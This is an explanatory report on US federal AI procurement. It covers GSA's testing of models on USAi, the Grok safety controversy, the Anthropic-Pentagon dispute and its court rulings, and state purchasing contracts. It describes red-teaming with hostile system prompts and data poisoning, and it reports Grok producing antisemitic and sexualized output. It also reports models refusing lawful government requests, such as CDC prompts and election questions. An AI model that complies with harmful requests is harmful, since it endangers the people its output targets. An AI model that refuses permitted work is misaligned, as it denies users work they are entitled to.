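Will reported that Tillipman greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the reduced version to have "significantly fewer harmful effects", though he and Corynne McSherry still worried about political misuse. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but thought several terms could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

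Among the largest corporate critics, Microsoft declined to comment on the final text, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will. Palantir's objection still applies to prime contractors that sell access to another company's model, because they remain responsible for carrying out the clause. Vendors can raise such objections again when GSA turns the deviation into a formal rule. At the start of October, GSA had not set a date for that.

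## How GSA tests models, and what happened with Grok

Every version of the AI clause kept GSA's right to test models, but the clause contains no tests. The agency already had its own, which it has used since the summer of 2025 to evaluate models for USAi, a shared platform where federal employees can try products from competing developers. The most contentious model it has tested is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA offered Grok for sale to the whole government but kept it off USAi.

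### A shared platform for trying out models

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. GSA opened USAi to other agencies that August with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. Employees can type questions on a chat page, and an agency's programmers can connect their own software to the same models through an API. An agency that likes a model can buy it through the ordinary federal marketplace or keep using it on USAi. One senior official described GSA as a "curator of sorts" and said it was looking mainly at American-made models.

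At a conference on June 11, 2026, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that more than 25 federal agencies were using USAi. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that his target was to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gives the target as 16, but cites MeriTalk as its source. "Sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike, so somebody may have misheard Lynch.

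The target was also set when USAi was free. In September, GSA announced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" on its website, according to Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. The exact rates are still to come, according to USAi's *Partnerships* page.

Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, told a webinar in October that with USAi, GSA handles "most of the boring work", meaning acquisition and testing, so that other agencies "can just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). An agency that relies on GSA's testing has less reason to build its own testing team. That saves money, but a mistake in one GSA evaluation can affect every agency that relied on it. OMB still requires agencies to test high-impact AI themselves. USAi's general tests cannot replace that work, because they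 don't use an agency's own claim files or follow its staff's routines.

### Three evaluations and a safety board

GSA runs three evaluations before adding a model to USAi. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, another measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. A good score on one evaluation is weak evidence of a good score on the others, since a model can answer questions about disability benefits accurately and still write racist jokes on request.

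Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained the approval process in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves "families" of related models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, if they pass its tests. Whitman said his staff would take the Grok results to a safety board and ask whether the family met the board's standards, so approval depends on officials' judgment as well as test scores.

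Approving whole families saves a lot of work. USAi's *API Documentation* lists ten models from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI, and developers keep releasing new ones. But a new version can behave worse than the one before it, which is why GSA's clause requires notice of changes that weaken a model's safeguards. Whitman did not explain how different a new version must be before GSA tests the family again. GSA warns that it may remove models that fall short of its standards and promises to notify users when it does.

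GSA's testers also vary the system prompt to attack a model "from as many angles as possible," Whitman said. They run it with no system prompt to see its default behavior, then with a normal one, and then with a "negative" one that pushes it toward bad behavior.

Suppose the testers send a model 100 requests for hateful text under each condition, and it complies with 10 when it has no system prompt, 2 when it has a normal one and 60 when it has a hostile one. The drop from 10 to 2 shows how much an operator's instructions help. The jump to 60 shows how little protection remains when somebody writes bad instructions, whether through malice or carelessness. An agency that wants a finished chatbot with a fixed prompt would care most about the result with a normal prompt. An agency building its own tool should also look at the other two results, because its programmers will write the instructions.

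Agencies can use USAi through a chat page or an API. The chat page comes with GSA's safeguards and system prompt, but an agency that uses the API is "fully responsible for security and safety". For models from OpenAI and xAI, GSA has switched on a Microsoft filter that screens for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, GSA adds nothing to the developers' own safeguards. GSA tells API users to repeat their tests whenever they change the model or the prompt.

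The chat page's system prompt covers some of what developers are supposed to do under the Unbiased AI Principles. GSA instructs the model to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", which is nearly the wording of the executive order. It also tells the model not to prefer any political view and to quickly steer users away from polarizing topics. The answers on the chat page therefore reflect GSA's instructions as well as the developer's training. An agency that tries a model there, likes its neutral tone and then buys it elsewhere may lose that tone unless it writes similar instructions.

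### Which criteria and results are public

GSA has made public the three areas it tests, the list of models on USAi and many of its chat instructions, but it shares the scores with a smaller audience. Agency administrators on USAi can see GSA's evaluation data and compare models on cost, speed, ease of use and sensitivity to bias. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told a conference in September 2025 that the platform allows "head-to-head model comparisons" and shows agencies the resulting scores, FedScoop reported.

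A GSA-affiliated user on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was developing a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF. A guide in one version of the project covers toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it tested models for misinformation or used any other red-teaming tools.

GSA has good reason to keep its test questions from developers, but it could publish a model's scores, such as its score for hate speech, without revealing the questions. Outside researchers could then check whether their own tests gave similar results.

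### The agreement with CAISI

On March 18, 2026, GSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the federal standards agency NIST, announced a memorandum of understanding to improve testing on USAi. According to GSA, CAISI supplies testing tools and advice on method, including how to choose benchmarks and interpret the scores. GSA supplies the platform and its connections across the government, so the two can test models on work that federal employees do.

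NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promised guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterward, in line with their own missions. GSA added that it and CAISI would write checklists for agencies assessing AI on their own.

The tools for use after deployment could matter more than the guidelines. Under GSA's clause, the vendor is the first to judge whether a model has become materially worse. If an agency could measure any decline itself, it could check the vendor's judgment.

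Neither agency announced delivery dates, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the guidelines, checklists or tools had reached agencies by December 2026. The March announcements focus on performance, security and how well systems function in daily work. They do not cover political neutrality, so agencies may still have to find their own way to measure what OMB's memo on the Unbiased AI Principles requires.

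### Grok goes on sale in 2025

Parts of the government had doubts about Grok before GSA took an interest. The Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue it during the Biden administration, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Officials there thought Grok had weak safeguards and that xAI had done too little red-teaming. In November 2024, the National Security Agency completed a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude.

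GSA staff met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. A file for an xAI service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a large government reseller, included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The agreement appeared to contain changes that software companies sometimes make for government customers, such as leaving out an indemnification clause, so the approval seems to have concerned the legal terms, not Grok's behavior.

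In July Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Somebody had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologized and blamed an update to a code path. If the instruction was the cause, a few words changed the chatbot's behavior without retraining. GSA's tests with different system prompts should catch this kind of failure.

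Days after apologizing, xAI announced Grok for Government and said every federal agency could buy its products through GSA, FedScoop reported. xAI also announced that Grok was on the Multiple Award Schedule. The same month, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The sale through GSA soon looked less certain. House Democrats wrote to the agency demanding information about its work with Grok. Carahsoft's page on xAI stopped listing a federal offer and kept only one for state and local governments. In August GSA announced steep discounts on models from OpenAI and Anthropic under OneGov, its program of government-wide price agreements, but no deal with xAI. Wired, a technology magazine, reported that an xAI deal had been close but fell through after the antisemitic outputs.

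GSA did not confirm that explanation. It told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that nobody should read a model's absence as "exclusion or a final determination". In July, two sources had told FedScoop that GSA had approved Grok for its internal chatbot, but Whitman said in August that the agency was only measuring Grok and had not put it into operation.

In September 2025 GSA announced a OneGov agreement with xAI after all. It gave agencies access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast at a nominal price until March 2027, with help from xAI engineers. Agencies could upgrade to subscriptions that met federal and military security standards, which suggests the basic offer did not meet them. GSA did not mention any safety results in its announcement. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's Federal Acquisition Service and had welcomed the agreement, later said the agency had put xAI's models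 through "a comprehensive internal review process".

Grok was still not on USAi when FedScoop reported the agreement, so agencies could order Grok through GSA but could not try it on the platform GSA had built for trying models.

### The finding of "unsafe compliance"

In January 2026 regulators in several countries were investigating Grok because users had prompted it to make sexualized images of women and apparent minors. Musk said xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that the US government had the authority and the obligation to suspend Grok pending a full safety review.

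There is a stronger case that the government could stop using Grok than that it had to. Agencies can generally stop using a product they no longer trust, but OMB's strictest rules cover only high-impact uses, so an office that drafted routine memos with Grok might have been following them. Branch also answered the objection that every language model has flaws, saying that problems with other models do not excuse a failure this serious.

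In February, Public Citizen sent OMB its third letter about Grok, signed by more than 30 organizations. The signatories wanted the government to bar Grok from federal systems. They called its failures "patently incompatible" with the administration's requirements for AI, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that a GSA team had sent the agency's leaders its own criticism of Grok. The team wrote that Grok's safety failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok too often did what a user asked when it should have refused.

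"Unguarded" presumably means that the testers had removed protective instructions and filters. If so, the finding does not show how Grok would have behaved with GSA's system prompt. It is most relevant to agencies that build their own tools, since they start without GSA's instructions. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, which means planting false or biased material in the data a system uses.

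According to the Journal's sources, Grok was not on USAi mainly because of safety concerns. GSA officials nevertheless had instructions to put xAI's logo on the site. The logo appeared there, but the site offered no xAI model.

Gruenbaum replied that GSA took AI safety seriously and had "followed established procedures" with Grok. He said the agency would "keep it on schedule", presumably meaning the Multiple Award Schedule. In the remarks the Journal quoted, he did not dispute the testers' finding. Public Citizen responded the same day with *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, in which Branch accused the administration of political favoritism toward Musk. The Journal's account shows that officials kept Grok on sale after a warning, but not why they did so.

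Days later, GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, which would have stopped models from refusing lawful government work because of a vendor's own policies. GSA's testers had criticized a model for refusing too little, but the two positions can be consistent because many harmful requests are not lawful government work. Still, a request alone often doesn't show whether an investigator or a criminal wrote it, so a vendor that removed refusals for investigators could easily remove them for others too.

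The Journal's sources said the government had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that GSA would not want answering the public's questions could therefore still suit a closed military exercise.

The Pentagon was going ahead with Grok anyway. Its responsible AI team had circulated memos on Grok's safety problems, and the team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform.

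### Slow uptake, then wider use

Civilian agencies adopted Grok slowly. FedScoop reported that by April 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were using it to varying degrees, and an Energy Department laboratory was trying it for research and drafting. The Department of Agriculture was the latest known user. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said that ChatGPT and Claude were "way more prominent" among the government technologists she spoke to. This is one researcher's impression, not a count of users. Price is unlikely to explain the difference, since an agency could get Grok for less than a dollar.

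Security approval may explain some of it. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application to FedRAMP, the program that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. xAI wanted approval at the High level, which covers the government's most sensitive unclassified work. To get it, xAI would have to meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment, which can take about two years in all. A FedRAMP marketplace entry that appears to be xAI's lists it as in process since April 10, 2026, with no authorizations yet.

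Wirtschafter worried that FedRAMP approval would undermine public trust in the government's use of AI, because Grok tends to give biased answers. FedRAMP's controls mostly concern how a company protects data and systems, so a chatbot that praised Hitler could in principle meet them.

The Pentagon approved Grok sooner. On August 31, 2026, it announced that Grok for Government was available on GenAI.mil (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The product, which the department now attributes to Starshield AI, has Impact Level 5 accreditation, so staff can use it with sensitive but unclassified information. The department suggested using it for market research and managing supplies.

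A month later, on September 29, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot run by GSA that answers the public's questions using information from about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said Grok and Google's Gemini power it. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began refusing "political questions".

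Retraining a model takes longer than an afternoon, so the site's operators probably changed its instructions or filters. The refusals also raise a problem with the Unbiased AI Principles. A chatbot that declines to discuss an election has not said anything false or favored a party, but it has left a factual question with a known answer unanswered. OpenAI's test for political bias counts refusal without a good reason as a fault.

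By late 2026, Grok was also available on USAi, which listed Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 among the models in its API, though availability varies by agency. USAi does not give the date GSA added them or the reason. The newer versions may have scored better. That explanation is less convincing for Grok 4, which GSA was already preparing to evaluate in August 2025, unless xAI changed the model without renaming it. GSA may have decided that Microsoft's filter made Grok safe enough, or its safety board may have changed its mind about the risk.

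### Selling, testing and authorizing are separate decisions

GSA kept Grok on sale despite its testers' warning, partly because different officials decide whether a company may sell a model, whether federal staff may try it on USAi, and whether an agency may use it in its work. These officials also look at different evidence.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
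| Sale through the Schedule or OneGov | GSA's acquisition officials | Prices and contract terms, plus an internal review in Grok's case | Schedule listing announced in July 2025; OneGov agreement from September 2025 |
| Admission to USAi | GSA's AI staff and safety board | Safety, performance and red-teaming results | Absent in February 2026; on the API list by late 2026 |
| Authorization for use | The agency that will use it, often relying on FedRAMP or a military accreditation | Security controls and the risks of the planned use | Accredited for GenAI.mil by August 2026; FedRAMP High apparently still in process |

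An API key for USAi does not count as authorization either. USAi tells agencies to obtain all required clearances before giving a tool to users.

The separation has advantages. The Schedule serves agencies with very different needs, and a model unsuitable for a public chatbot may still be useful in a war game. If one failed test removed a product from sale everywhere, GSA's safety team would be deciding for every agency whether it could buy the product, using tests that few people outside the government can examine.

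But the separation works only if the buyer knows how the model performed. A contracting officer who finds Grok in GSA's catalog might reasonably assume that GSA was satisfied with its behavior, especially since GSA promised "secure access" in its announcement. The officer would naturally check USAi, where administrators compare the scores of the models on offer. A model that GSA has kept off the platform may have no scores there, so the worst results could be the hardest for a buyer to find. GSA could fix this by giving agencies its evaluation of every language model it sells, including those it has not admitted to USAi.

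## Anthropic's usage limits and the government's demand for any lawful use

In early 2026, while GSA's testers were criticizing Grok for refusing too few requests, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to put fewer limits on Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept two. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

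### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic was already a military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in 2025. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

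In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for military customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the company refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

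Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could resolve the concern about warfare, but the concern about surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law.

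DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in either use and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous". For example, if an agency lawfully bought location records on millions of Americans and had Claude search them, Anthropic might call that surveillance even if the agency's lawyers did not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer included "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

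Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. A day before the deadline, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

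### Who should decide what is an acceptable use

The government's best argument is democratic. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the officials in charge, but nobody elected Anthropic. A vendor's limits also cause a practical problem, because a commander cannot safely plan around a tool whose maker may dispute the plan. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

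Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would worry about the delay from making such a call during a military operation.

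Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, especially when it knows better than the buyer how the product fails. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because the weapons question is partly about whether Claude works well enough, while a developer has no special claim to say what surveillance law should be. But Anthropic's refusal did not decide the country's surveillance policy, since the Pentagon could buy a different model.

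The government can reasonably refuse a product that comes with conditions, and Anthropic can reasonably refuse to sell without them. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits are about the steps the government took beyond declining to buy.

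### Usage policies, technical controls and trained refusals

Whether a contract can remove a limit depends on how the developer imposes it. A usage policy is a set of rules the customer accepts. Technical controls, such as filters and monitoring, operate around the model. Trained refusals come from the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model is deployed.

| Type of limit | In Claude Gov | What a contract clause can do without retraining |
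|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Override it completely by changing the wording |
| Technical controls | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and could not block an answer | Make the company that runs the controls relax or remove them |
| Trained refusals | Anthropic's training shaped how the model responded | Very little, because the developer has to train a new version |

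The two disputed limits were in Anthropic's usage policy. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Signing the amendment would not by itself have changed the answers the Pentagon's copy of Claude gave, but it would have removed Anthropic's right to object if it learned of a forbidden use.

An "any lawful use" clause also cannot make a model perform a lawful task that it has learned to refuse. GSA accepted this in its March draft. Rewording the system prompt may reduce some of these refusals, but a buyer can't count on that.

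Claude had already refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, who used the ordinary commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A contract clause could have obliged Anthropic to help, but the refusals would have continued until somebody changed the product.

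### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement for classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes part of the contract, which lets the department use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

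OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls to enforce those limits. The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where the company runs its own safety systems. These include classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update. The company does not supply versions without safety training or install its models on edge devices (hardware in the field), where they might control a weapon. It criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

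That criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its policy. But The Decoder noted that "all lawful purposes" is open to broad interpretation. Classifiers are also poor at catching mass surveillance, because a request to summarize one person's travel records looks the same whether an analyst is investigating a single suspect or working through a list of a million people. If the larger program is lawful, OpenAI may struggle to argue that the contract forbids it.

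OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

The terms that Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Hegseth's January order covered all Pentagon contracts for AI services, so it applied to theirs too. Hegseth also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Neither fact shows whether Google or xAI kept its own limits in filters or training.

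### A ban across the whole government

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted an order for the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense.

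GSA declared its support for the president the same day and told agencies that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. Agencies that used Claude through USAi lost that access, whatever they used it for and even if they had no complaint about it. GSA's August 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered all three branches of government. The California court's account of GSA's response covers USAi but not the later status of that agreement or of Anthropic's Schedule listing.

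Other agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury ended its use. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage companies, also dropped Anthropic, although the dispute was about weapons and surveillance. A company that had been using Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model.

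Trump's order caused this spread, and agencies with their own contracts also obeyed it. Shared purchasing made the spread faster, because GSA could remove Claude from many agencies with one notice. Shared purchasing also gave those agencies less chance to ask whether the Pentagon's reasons applied to them.

On March 26, the California court temporarily blocked the ban. By late 2026, USAi again offered Anthropic's models.

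### The California ruling on retaliation

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and the case over each went to a different court. The California case concerned Section 3252, a military purchasing law that Congress passed in 2010. It allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems.

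On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

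Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

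The officials' motive was hard to establish because Anthropic had both refused a contract term and criticized the Pentagon in public. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

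The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer, because courts then weigh its interest in running its operations against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that the government had gone beyond its role as a customer by banning Anthropic everywhere and telling private companies to cut ties with it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the balancing test, which is more lenient toward the government. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by announcing the punishment before giving the company a chance to respond.

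GSA and seven other civilian agencies argued that dropping Claude was "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this because the agencies were openly carrying out Trump's order, and she ruled their actions unlawful. She ruled for five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one of the claims because they had taken only interim steps. Under her decision, every agency can still stop buying Claude for a lawful reason. For example, GSA could presumably remove a model from USAi for failing a safety test, but not to punish its developer for criticizing the president.

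Supporters of Anthropic had asked for a broader ruling. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards themselves, as design choices. Lin based her decision on Anthropic's statements about its limits, so she did not rule on that harder question.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two laws are separate sources of authority. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the case continued. In the order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges were reluctant to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted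 vendor" during a major conflict.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its function. In the majority's view, Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude, even with good intentions. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

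The majority accepted the Pentagon's fears for two main reasons. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a Pentagon contractor. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

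Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models had helped it in California, but it did not persuade the majority, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic's training shapes each of them. Katsas wrote that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is the majority's best point. The Pentagon tests every version before using it, but no test covers every situation that might arise in a war.

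The same reasoning applies to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. It may apply even more strongly to OpenAI, which runs its models on a live service and can update the classifiers while the Pentagon is using them. A trained refusal doesn't automatically disqualify a company, because the law requires a written finding that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted the Pentagon's "clean break" instead of a closer look at how each contractor used Claude, which makes the second requirement easier to meet.

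On free speech, the appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The two courts were judging partly different conduct. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, while the appeals court reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

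Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law therefore does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being called a security threat. Henderson has a good answer if the majority points to the breadth of "any person", because a buyer can easily see and reject a limit printed in a contract.

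### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had treated any error over notice as harmless because the Pentagon later gave Anthropic its reasons and Anthropic failed to change the Pentagon's mind.

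Some outside commentators also criticized the ruling. The technology trade group CCIA warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's explanations described different threats. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

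Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but civilian agencies can still buy Claude. A reseller with a claims-processing tool built on Claude could therefore offer it to the Department of Veterans Affairs, but would need a version built on another model to sell to the Army.

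## State master contracts and shared local templates

GSA's AI clause covers only GSA's own contracts, so states, cities and counties have to write AI terms into their own. They also buy through shared contracts, some of which are older than ChatGPT.

### Joining another state's contract

NASPO ValuePoint (2026), the cooperative purchasing program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, coordinates master contracts that one "lead state" negotiates for other states to use. Another state joins by signing a participating addendum with the vendor it wants. Its cities and counties can then buy under the contract too, unless the addendum excludes them. If the state has not joined, a local body can still use the contract with permission from the state's chief procurement officer.

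Utah leads NASPO's Cloud Solutions contracts, which run from 2016 to 2026. An AI term in Utah's master agreements would have reached every buyer, but the contracts began six years before ChatGPT came out. New products still reach buyers through them because NASPO ValuePoint lets software developers sell through resellers that already hold a master agreement. The State of Iowa's *NASPO ValuePoint Participating Addendum* with the consultancy Deloitte covers everything on Deloitte's page of the NASPO website, so the range of products can presumably grow without a new signature.

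States that expect to join a master agreement may attach their own conditions, including AI terms, to the lead state's solicitation. NASPO ValuePoint passes these to bidders "for informational purposes only", and the lead state does not negotiate them or put them into the master agreement. If a state attached AI terms to the solicitation but left them out of the addendum it later signed, its contract would not include them.

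The addendum is the best place for AI terms because NASPO ValuePoint ranks it first in its standard order of precedence. An agency's own order ranks third, behind the master agreement, so an order can add a test only if the master agreement doesn't prohibit it. The state also has leverage when negotiating the addendum, since under NASPO ValuePoint's terms the vendor may not deliver anything until both sides have signed it. But the lead state and NASPO ValuePoint generally don't take part in the negotiations, so a vendor could accept strict AI terms from California and refuse them to a state that buys less.

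California used this step in December 2024, when *Participating Addendum Number 7-17-70-40-05 Amendment 4* added a section on generative AI to the state's agreement with Carahsoft, a reseller that also handles many federal sales. Carahsoft must tell the state in writing if a service includes any "previously unreported GenAI technology", including a subcontractor's. The state can order Carahsoft to stop using new or undisclosed AI that materially affects functionality, risk or performance, and can treat a failure to disclose as grounds for immediate termination. The state can also add stricter provisions later, at its sole discretion and at no extra cost.

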